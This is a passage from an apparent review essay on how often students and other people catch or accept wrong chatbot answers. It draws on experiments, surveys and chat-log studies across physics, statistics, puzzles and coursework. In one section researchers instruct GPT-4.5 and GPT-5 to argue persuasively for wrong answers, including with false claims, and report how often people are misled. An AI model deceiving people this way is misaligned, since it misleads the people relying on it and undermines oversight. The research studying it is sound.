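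Students can also miss errors in feedback on their own work. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated the correctness of a language model's feedback on their solutions. Their ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5 in the 27 cases where the feedback was correct and 4.0 in the nine where it was wrong. The difference was not significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected with only nine cases of wrong feedback. At least one student noticed an error, replying "My solution is correct" after the system rejected a correct solution because of its unusual choice of axes.

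Wrong feedback doesn't always stop people from learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues ran a preregistered trial, meaning they set the study plan in advance. They randomly assigned 252 learners on a maths tutoring system to four groups, and everyone worked on twelve problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received no feedback. The researchers measured learning as the rise in scores on identical questions before and after the problems.

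Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who received no feedback. So did learners with accurate feedback, but not those whose feedback was wrong half the time. The extended abstract gives no effect sizes and is inconsistent about whether learners found the always-wrong feedback more useful or less.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. These learners spent more time on the tasks and felt more confused than learners without feedback. Learners also rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who knew more maths at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback. Constant errors may be easier to notice than occasional ones, which would fit the weaker result for the middle group. Unfortunately, students using current chatbots are much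 more likely to meet occasional errors than constant ones.

The kind of error probably matters as well. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found that people who saw incorrect explanations learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, though less than people who saw correct explanations. The incorrect explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers, but someone can still learn the right method from an explanation with an arithmetic slip. Li's chatbot gave false information about the topic itself, and a learner who believed it would repeat the mistake in any problem that depended on that information.

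### Why did students catch 92% of errors in one study and 15% in the other?

The two percentages have different baselines. Deutsch and Oca required a verdict on every solution, so a student guessing at random would have caught about half of the errors. Li's study gave learners an optional button, so a learner who did nothing caught none. A student who thinks a solution is slightly more likely to be wrong than right will mark it wrong if she has to choose, but may well move on if she doesn't. Human overseers can be in either position, depending on whether they must approve each output or can just step in when something seems wrong.

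But reluctance to press the button can't easily explain the whole gap. If Li's learners had been as good at telling right from wrong as Deutsch and Oca's students (d′ = 2.2), they would have caught about 46% of the chatbot's errors even if they had reported only 1% of its correct replies. To catch only 15% of the errors, they would have had to report fewer than one correct reply in a thousand. It is more likely that they were also worse at recognising errors.

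Knowledge of the topic is the most obvious reason for the difference. Deutsch and Oca's students were judging basic material from courses they had taken or were taking, whereas Li's participants were using the chatbot to learn statistics. The other studies also suggest that asking students to judge an answer isn't enough if they don't know the topic well. The Göttingen students' only task was to rate every answer, but they still rated a wrong answer to the unfamiliar fluids question almost as highly as the correct one. Many of Borse's lab groups also gave high scores to a solution that they showed little sign of having checked.

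Divided attention probably made it harder for Li's learners to find errors. They were trying to understand new ideas and solve practice problems while watching for errors, whereas Deutsch and Oca's students only had to judge four short solutions. Li's learners may also have been less suspicious. None of these studies changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

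Learners did not necessarily believe the 85% of errors they didn't report. Some may have doubted a reply without pressing the button, and others may have missed the error but never used the false information. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats detecting an error and adopting it as separate outcomes.

The practice scores from the first study allow a rough estimate of how many errors learners adopted. Suppose learners always got a practice problem wrong when an error misled them, and otherwise did as well as the group with the error-free chatbot. The errors must then have misled them 50% to 62% of the time for accuracy to fall from 60–66% to 25–30%. The true share would be higher if some misled learners still got the right answer, and lower if some learners recognized an error but lost time or confidence because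 of it. By this estimate, the false acceptance rate was closer to 55% than to 85%, and learners neither reported nor adopted about a quarter to a third of the errors.

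## How often do people follow wrong advice when experimenters control the chatbot's accuracy?

In a controlled-accuracy experiment, researchers choose at random when the chatbot's advice is wrong, and a comparison group answers the same questions without advice. This design can show what a student would have answered without the chatbot's mistake, which few of the studies so far can do.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one puzzle from the original test, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it took to cover half the lake. Many people think of 24 days, but a patch that covered half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on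 day 25. The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day. Checking an answer this way takes a few seconds and needs no special knowledge, whereas the students in the physics and statistics studies often didn't know enough to test an answer.

Each participant got seven reworded puzzles of this type. Some worked alone, while others had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation either way. For the lily pad puzzle, it would have recommended either 47 days or 24. If people asked about anything else, it replied normally.

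The 359 participants in Study 1 came to a university laboratory. The 121 who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

### How many of those errors did the chatbot cause?

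Hackaday's *are we surrendering our thinking to machines* (2026) describes this result as people failing 80% of the time to spot errors they could have caught. The 80% figure excludes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Including those, people consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to give one.

The 79.8% also includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The newer scoring scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe would leave these cases out, but it requires people's answers from before the advice, which Shaw and Nave did not collect.

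The figures allow an estimate of how much wrong advice hurt people who opened the chat. When the chatbot was right, they answered correctly 92.7% of the time. For the overall score to be 71.0%, people who left the chat closed must have scored about 45%, almost the same as the group without a chatbot. So the people who opened the chat were probably about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, and would have scored about 46% on their own. By the same reasoning, they scored only about 19% when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice therefore eliminated nearly six in ten of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. That is lower than 80%, but still a large effect for puzzles that people can check so quickly.

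People rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, half the rough figure of 1.2 for the German physics students who rated ChatGPT's replies.

Participants with the chatbot also reported higher overall confidence, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot raised accuracy overall. With half of the chatbot's answers right, participants who used it scored about 51% on average, about 5 points more than people working alone. But confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

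### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make people rely more on the chatbot. In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had no limit. On the one puzzle everyone did without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with the time limit did not open the chat more often (49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% without a limit) or follow more of its wrong answers (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

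People under time pressure were worse at finding the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data from all three studies, these people corrected only 6.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. They rejected another 13.8% but still got the puzzle wrong, about 8 points more than without time pressure. Some of them may have run out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer.

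In Study 3, Shaw and Nave paid about half of the 450 online participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had not just become more suspicious. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group.

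Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% for the puzzle they did alone. Payment and feedback had made them much better at solving puzzles alone, but wrong advice undid much of that improvement. Because the same people got both payment and feedback, the study can't show which helped.

Across the three studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to follow them.

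### Is this "cognitive surrender"?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output "with minimal scrutiny" instead of relying on their own intuition or working the problem out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a limited task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Other researchers use this distinction in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) to explain their finding that students retained less knowledge with generative AI when calculators and search engines had not had that effect, but they don't test the distinction directly.

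"Surrender" describes a state of mind, but Shaw and Nave classify responses by the final answer. When people opened the chat and saw a wrong answer, they followed it in 73.2% of cases across the three studies, which counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would therefore count as having surrendered. The measure also can't detect surrender when the chatbot is right, because careful and careless people then give the same answer.

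The behaviour may not be new either. Hackaday points out that drivers were following faulty GPS directions into lakes decades ago, and the students in Skitka's flight simulations often followed an automated aid's wrong recommendations. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader tendency to stop deliberating. The distinction could be useful, but their main evidence for surrender is that people make specific errors after wrong advice.

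It can also be sensible to follow a chatbot without checking. Shaw and Nave accept this in their paper, and Nave said in an interview, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), that if the AI is right "it makes sense to surrender to it". The participants did not know that the researchers had arranged for half of the answers to be wrong, so anyone who had found ChatGPT reliable on similar questions had some reason to trust it. The people in Study 3 who learned after every puzzle whether they had been right had less reason to. They had evidence that the chatbot made mistakes and could have checked its answers quickly, but they still followed 58% of the wrong ones.

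### How accurate does the chatbot have to be?

In these experiments the chatbot was wrong half of the time, far more often than a current chatbot would be on such puzzles. The results can still show how accurate a chatbot would have to be for access to it to help. Suppose it is right on a share q of the puzzles and people behave as they did in Study 1. Their average score is then 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q). Access makes no difference on average when this equals 45.8, the score of people working alone:

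71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

39.5q = 14.3

q ≈ 0.36

Access helped on average if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is this low because a right answer from the chatbot raised people's scores by 25 points, while a wrong one lowered them by only 14. The drop was smaller because people working alone already got most of the puzzles wrong.

The same calculation for Study 3 gives a higher threshold for people who received payment and feedback.

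| | Score alone | Score when the AI is right | Score when the AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The last two thresholds are less precise because Study 3 measured how well people did without the chatbot using only one puzzle per person. But the pattern makes sense, because people who can solve more of the problems themselves have less to gain from good advice and more to lose from bad advice. A chatbot therefore has to be more accurate to improve a strong student's score than to improve a weak student's.

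The calculation assumes that people behave the same however accurate the chatbot is, which is unlikely. If the chatbot were nearly always right, people might stop checking and solve fewer than 31.5% of the puzzles it got wrong. At worst, they would solve none of those, and the break-even point in Study 1 would rise to 45.8/71.0, or about 65%. A current chatbot would easily exceed that on puzzles like these. The average also treats every correct answer as equally valuable, which suits a quiz better than a job where one missed error can do serious harm.

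### Do people learn when not to trust a chatbot?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right or wrong at random, so its past answers didn't help people predict the next one. A student who uses the same chatbot every week might learn how reliable it is and adjust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

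Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, GPT-4.5 (another OpenAI model), for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

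The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. The experiments therefore tested persuasion as well as trust, since a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake has not been told to argue for it. Participants knew that the chatbot might be wrong and that they should think critically about its claims.

The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer in the last conversation of each of the first three experiments, which all used undergraduates. "Feedback" means that participants were told the correct answer after giving their own.

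| Experiment | Feedback | Last question | Advisor always right before | Advisor half right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | one the participant was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | one the participant was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | one the participant was confidently right about | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | no | one the participant was confidently right about | 38% | not tested | 48% |

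In Experiment 1, the 123 participants got feedback after every conversation. The advisor that was always wrong became less persuasive during the first four conversations. When it disagreed with participants, it persuaded 56% of them in the first and 35% in the fourth. But it still persuaded participants in 61% of the last conversations. Jones and colleagues had deliberately chosen last questions that people were unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. They estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance.

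The 61% does not measure how often people accepted wrong answers, because the advisor's last answer was right for about half of the participants. Across all three groups in Experiment 1, the advisor persuaded participants in 82% of the last conversations when it argued for a wrong answer and 76% when it argued for a right one, which is not a significant difference. Participants often changed their minds but did not become more accurate, with 51% having the right answer before the last conversation and 47% afterwards.

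In Experiment 2, the 128 participants received no feedback, and they followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times.

The results of Experiment 3 are easier to interpret. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer because of the advice. Without feedback, 48% switched when the advisor had always been wrong and 38% when it had always been right. The difference is not significant, so it is not evidence that people prefer a bad advisor, but these students were no less likely to follow an advisor with a bad record.

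Feedback protected people from the bad advisor, which persuaded only 21% of them. With the good advisor, feedback seems to have made students more likely to accept a wrong answer. After four conversations in which feedback confirmed that the advisor was right, 67% of students gave up a correct answer when the advisor was finally wrong, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Students learned from feedback how far to trust the advisor in general, but not how to recognise a wrong answer. Current chatbots are usually right on routine problems, so feedback would mostly confirm their answers and might make a rare error harder to catch.

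This may also explain part of the result in Shaw and Nave's Study 3. Their chatbot was wrong half the time, so feedback would have given people repeated reasons to doubt it. If the chatbot had been more accurate, feedback might not have led people to reject nearly as many more wrong answers.

Half of the students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer and had no conversation. On the last question, 17% of them switched answers, compared with 42% of those who talked to the advisor. A wrong answer is evidently easier to resist when it comes without reasons, and chatbots nearly always give reasons.

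### Noticing an error without losing trust

Students who got no feedback could still partly tell when the advisor was wrong. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the advisor disagreed with these students, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet the students who resisted wrong answers early on did not become more suspicious of the advisor later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. They seem to need someone else to confirm that the advisor was wrong before they draw that conclusion.

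Distrust did not always stop people from following advice either. After Experiment 1, students rated the reliability of the advisor that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7, although they had followed it in 61% of the last conversations. They also rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them as about equally likely explanations for its wrong advice. This could matter for human oversight because a person who mistakes deliberate deception for honest errors may respond too mildly.

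A language model assigned to defend a wrong answer can fail to keep defending it. One question, a version of the lily pad puzzle, asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 was assigned to argue for day 5, it gave up that answer in 54% of the conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, it never gave up its assigned answer. Arguing with a chatbot may therefore be more likely to expose an error when the wrong answer quickly leads to a contradiction.

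Confidence helped people hold on to correct answers. Jones and colleagues combined data from all four experiments and estimated that, among people who were right, a wrong argument from the AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who described themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no better at resisting the AI. People who liked to think hard were somewhat better at resisting it, as in Shaw and Nave's studies.

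In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and paired those receiving advice with either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of advisor had to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone receiving advice got feedback. Across all conversations, people agreed with GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time and with the human advisor's 65% of the time. In the last conversation, people agreed with the AI's answer 90% of the time if GPT-5 had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record helped them very little.

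GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before they had any evidence about its accuracy. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. That seems broadly right, but the 83% figure is a little misleading, because the advisors were arguing for the right answer in about 80% of first conversations and only about half of the last ones. In a fairer comparison, where the advisor was right about half the time at both points, a good record raised GPT-5's persuasion rate from 74% to 90%.

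The experiments probably overstate how easily a chatbot's ordinary mistakes would persuade someone. The researchers told GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to persuade, participants earned nothing for being right, and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who doubted one could only choose the other. Five short conversations are also very different from months of use. But the effect of feedback appeared both when the researchers compared separate experiments and when they assigned feedback at random. In ordinary coursework, a student may learn the correct answer immediately from an online homework system, a week later from a marked problem set, or never. A person who reviews an AI's work may wait even longer to find out that it was wrong.

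### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, students and overseers can say that they don't know, and leave a question blank or ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 adults recruited online, that tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this.

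Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could skip any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which got the questions wrong almost every time. Stronger models from 2026 did much better, but all the ones the researchers tried failed on the hardest question.

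In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a nearly identical experiment with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Marcoccia and colleagues then ran three larger experiments in which some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the AI summary at the top of search results.

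| Share of questions that people declined to answer | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, advice on request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. Without payment, 9.2% of their answers were correct on average over the last three experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. So the advice must have replaced some correct answers that people with AI would have given on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge with wrong ones. Yet in Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, they rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

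Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice less often and, when AI was available, gave more correct answers. In Study 4, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the AI's advice and made no difference among those who didn't. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the figures are clear.) Payment had a much smaller effect on how often people declined to answer, even though declining would often have saved them money, because anyone with less than an even chance of being right did better to say "I don't know". In Study 2, the average results imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions and people without it about 8 cents.

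Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong to separate overreliance from sensible delegation, and they conclude that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know the tool was unreliable. They might well have expected an AI to be right about film trivia, and someone who has just looked up an answer has a better reason to give one than someone who hasn't. So the fall in "I don't know" responses is not irrational in itself. The participants' high confidence is harder to justify, because they had little evidence that this AI knew such obscure details.

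These experiments used online adults and film trivia rather than students and coursework, and the researchers have not tested what happens when the AI is usually right. Most of the answers people give instead of saying "I don't know" would then be correct, and a student would gain marks from them. But a teacher could no longer use her "I don't know" responses to see which parts of the course she hadn't understood.

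## How do students check answers in everyday coursework?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the problems and often the chatbot's mistakes. Students doing ordinary coursework decide when to use a chatbot. They can also consult lecture notes and classmates, and they have other work to hand in. Researchers have studied this setting with interviews, surveys and chat logs. They rarely know which of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so they can describe students' habits but seldom calculate a false acceptance rate.

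### Copying near a deadline

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, interviewed 16 computer science students for about an hour and a half each. The students brought 50 recent conversations with chatbots, including ChatGPT running GPT-5. They marked which parts of the replies they had copied and which they had used to help their own thinking, and explained why. Their accounts were probably more accurate than answers to a questionnaire because they had the real conversations in front of them, although they chose which ones to share.

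Only six students shared logs about quizzes, and five of them had used the chatbot to solve the problems. Four of the five said that near a deadline they copied the answers and did not look at them again after submitting. But all five said that when they had enough time, they preferred to follow the reasoning in the chatbot's solution. One of the four also said he studied a quiz properly if it was linked to an exam, but "otherwise, I just copy the answer".

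Time pressure did not make people follow more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A deadline may work differently, because a student with several assignments due can decide to spend no time on one of them. Five students are too few to show how common this is.

Students can also follow a chatbot's reasoning without verifying it. Three of the five said they followed it partly to look for hallucinations, which are false statements or invented sources that a chatbot presents as fact. The others may have only wanted to learn the method, and a reader can follow every step of a wrong solution and still find it convincing.

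Students can partly check a chatbot's code by running it. Six of the nine students who shared logs about programming projects copied the chatbot's code, ran it and pasted any error message back into the chat until the program worked. This catches code that crashes, but not code that runs and gives the wrong result. Physics students lack even this partial check, because a wrong speed produces no error message.

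None of the 16 students felt that a hallucination had misled them. They said the problem is well known and that they stay alert to it. But a student who doesn't notice a wrong answer has no reason to feel misled, so their reports are weak evidence that they caught the chatbot's errors.

### How students say they spot mistakes

In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe how they identify hallucinations (*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 2026). Two said they couldn't, and seven did not answer. The other 54 made 96 usable comments, of which 46% mentioned some form of verification. The rest described noticing that something seemed wrong, for instance that the reply was illogical or too general, or that it gave no sources.

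Students can catch errors this way only if the errors look odd. The wrong speed in the two-cart example doesn't look odd, and neither did the wrong answer about the paper scraps in the Göttingen study. One of the engineering students had seen a chatbot write circuit-board code that looked correct and failed only when tested.

Shoufan and Esmaeil also counted going back to the same chatbot as verification. About 30% of the verification comments described doing this, for example by repeating the question or asking the chatbot how confident it was. The other 70% described running the code or checking against lecture slides, books or other sources. So only about a third of all 96 comments mentioned checking the answer without relying on the same chatbot.

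Asking a chatbot the same question again can help because, as one student pointed out, an answer that keeps changing is probably a guess. But asking again won't expose an error that the model makes every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions. Some students had also noticed that a chatbot may agree with a wrong solution they propose, so its agreement is a poor check on their work.

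These percentages are shares of comments, and one student could make several. The question also presupposed that students identify hallucinations, and it didn't cover how often they look for them.

A larger survey has a similar weakness. For *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, Ibitoye and Popoola (2026) surveyed 225 students, most of them in computing, between February and April 2026. About 84% said they had received incorrect or misleading answers from a chatbot. About 35% agreed that they sometimes copied or relied on its output without fully understanding it, while 42% strongly disagreed. Ibitoye and Popoola write that 166 people answered these questions, but the percentages don't fit 166. They fit 31 people or a multiple of 31 (26 out of 31 is 83.87%, the exact figure in the paper), so the results may come from far fewer than 166 people.

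The 84% means that most of these students have caught a chatbot being wrong at least once, but it doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The 35% doesn't measure unchecked answers either, because checking an answer is different from understanding it. A student can confirm a solution to an equation by substituting it back without understanding how the chatbot found it, or understand an explanation without checking whether it is true.

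Ibitoye and Popoola also asked students to describe the strategy they found most effective for getting useful results. Of the 111 strategies students mentioned, 46 involved giving the chatbot detailed context and only 16 involved verification. The researchers conclude that students put more effort into steering the chatbot than into checking it. They may be right, but asking how to get useful results invites answers about writing prompts. As an example of verification, they quote a student who likes to use the chatbot "to check answers when no answer key is provided", but she seems to be checking her own answers rather than the chatbot's.

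### Confidence in checking

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share who felt able to check the solution to a difficult problem rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. Hümmer and colleagues argue that the hard part of working with AI is shifting from finding solutions to verifying them. This is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it, because the drop between the first and last waves amounts to about four people, and some respondents left and others joined between waves.

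The survey also included four mathematics problems with known answers, so confidence can be compared with results. The hardest was to find the most profitable plan under a set of constraints. Respondents could consult ChatGPT.

| Hardest problem | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT | 41% | 44% | 64% |
| Thought the solution was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Said they could prove it was correct | 67% | 64% | 80% |
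| Gave the correct answer | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Confidence rose sharply while accuracy did not, but the rows describe different groups of people. In the third wave, the 94% who were confident appears to be 15 of 16 people, while the 48% who were correct is 11 of 23. (One summary table in the paper gives 13% instead of 48%, which contradicts the paper's own counts.) Even if all 11 correct answers came from the 15 confident people, four of those 15 were wrong. Some respondents were therefore overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy may be much smaller than the difference between 94% and 48%.

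The same people were more cautious about AI in general. In the third wave, only one of 22 believed that all of an AI's answers to complex problems were correct. Students in experiments by Jones and colleagues similarly rated an advisor as unreliable but still followed its advice. Doubting chatbots in general evidently does not make people doubt a particular answer.

Hümmer and colleagues don't report whether the wrong answers came from people who used ChatGPT or people who worked alone, so we can't tell how many of the chatbot's errors people accepted, or whether it made any errors on these problems.

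Students probably overstate how carefully they check answers. They know that teachers expect them to check, and what people say about checking can differ from what they do, as with the pilots and the false fire warning. None of these surveys compared students' reports with their own behavior, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some reports may understate checking, since a student who glances at the units of an answer may not think that worth mentioning.

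### How often do students ask for the answer outright?

Chat logs don't rely on students' memories, which can be unreliable. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from a chatbot built into a commercial learning platform. The data cover 11,406 student enrolments in 200 classes at ten institutions in spring 2025. About 61% of the students used the chatbot at least once, producing 113,255 sessions (stretches of conversation on a single topic).

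The researchers used software to sort the sessions into four groups by features such as length, timing and wording. They called 10.4% of the sessions "shallow". These were short and contained a lot of pasted material and direct requests for answers. Shallow sessions made up 15.4% of sessions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses and 8.6% in other courses.

The share of sessions in which students asked for answers outright may not be exactly 10.4%, because sessions in the other groups could also contain pasted questions. The software recognised pasting and answer requests from signs such as uploaded images of quizzes, very long prompts and phrases like "give me the answer to". It could not distinguish students who wanted to copy an answer from those who had already solved the problem and wanted to compare results.

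A student's next session was shallow 47% of the time after a shallow session and 7% of the time after one that the researchers classed as deep. This could be a habit, but it could also reflect the course, since a class with many online quizzes gives every student more questions to paste.

The timing of the sessions fits part of what Lin's students said. Students pasted least in sessions near the end of the semester, when they were preparing for exams. Students who can't use the chatbot in an exam have a reason to learn the method. Shallow sessions were spread fairly evenly over the semester, but this is weak evidence about deadlines, because assignments can be due in any week. Chen and colleagues had deadline dates for some classes but do not report whether students pasted more just before them.

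Direct requests appear to be more common on a general-purpose chatbot. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 574,740 academic conversations from accounts with university email addresses. In 47% of them, users asked for something directly, with little back-and-forth. That figure combines requests to solve problems with requests to produce content such as text. Each type made up at least 23% of conversations, so direct requests to solve a problem must have made up about 23% or 24%.

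The gap between 10% and 47% doesn't show that students behave worse outside a course platform, because the two studies used different definitions and different kinds of chatbot. A direct question can also be harmless, as when a student asks for a definition. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users in Anthropic's data but 5.4% of students in the United States. Downes, in *How University Students Use Claude*, also suspects that the data include a fair number of teachers, because some conversations look like lesson preparation.

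### Can a chat log show whether someone checked?

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) tried to detect careful use directly in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, with users of all kinds. The researchers could observe only 11 of the 24 behaviours they consider signs of skilled AI use in a conversation. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning than in other conversations.

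One explanation is that finished-looking work discourages questions, which would fit the high scores that many of Borse's lab groups gave a polished physics solution. But as Anthropic points out, users may also have run the program or shown the document to a colleague, checks that would not appear in the chat. The data also include only conversations with several exchanges, so they omit anyone who stopped after the first answer, whether or not they then checked it in a textbook.

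The people in these studies may also differ from other students. Most of those interviewed or surveyed studied computing, so they probably know more than average about how chatbots fail, and they can test code by running it. Chen and colleagues chose the classes that used the chatbot most. Enthusiastic users might check less because they trust the chatbot, or more because they have seen it make mistakes, so it isn't clear which way this choice biases the results.

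Measuring how many wrong answers students accept in real coursework requires knowing which replies were wrong and what the students then handed in. Zheng and colleagues came closest in their study of short quizzes from autumn 2023, which had both the students' conversations with GPT-4 and their submitted answers. When GPT-4 gave wrong advice, students followed it 54% of the time, which is within the range found in the experiments. But the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether GPT-4 had been wrong and whether the student had followed it. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human experts in just over 85% of the cases the researchers compared, so the 54% is approximate.

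Even these data provide little evidence about checking. Of the 26 conversations in which students did not follow the chatbot's wrong advice, only nine ended in a correct quiz answer. In the other 17, some students may have spotted the error but been unable to solve the problem, while others may have ignored the chatbot altogether. Across all the conversations, students submitted their answers an average of about two minutes after the chatbot's last message. That is long enough to check many short problems on paper, but the logs don't record what students did in that time.

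## Does solving problems with a chatbot change what students can do without it?

A student who can solve a problem herself can check a chatbot's answer by working the problem again. Otherwise she has to rely on other tests, such as checking the units or trying an extreme case, and she may not know enough to use those. The Göttingen physics students, for example, found one faulty answer almost as convincing as the correct one when the question was new to them. So if practising with a chatbot leaves students less able to solve problems alone, it could also make them worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes.

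Some answers are much easier to check than to find, so the connection isn't exact. A student can confirm that x = 3 solves x³ − 5x = 12 by putting 3 into the equation, even if she has forgotten how to solve a cubic. Word problems are harder to check. To check the speed of the two carts, she has to know that the collision conserves momentum, which is also most of what she needs to solve the problem.

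### The Turkish high-school trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how practice with a chatbot affects later work without one. The paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, explains that people have to check an AI's work because they can't easily predict which tasks it will get wrong, and that they may not be able to check it if they never learned the underlying skills.

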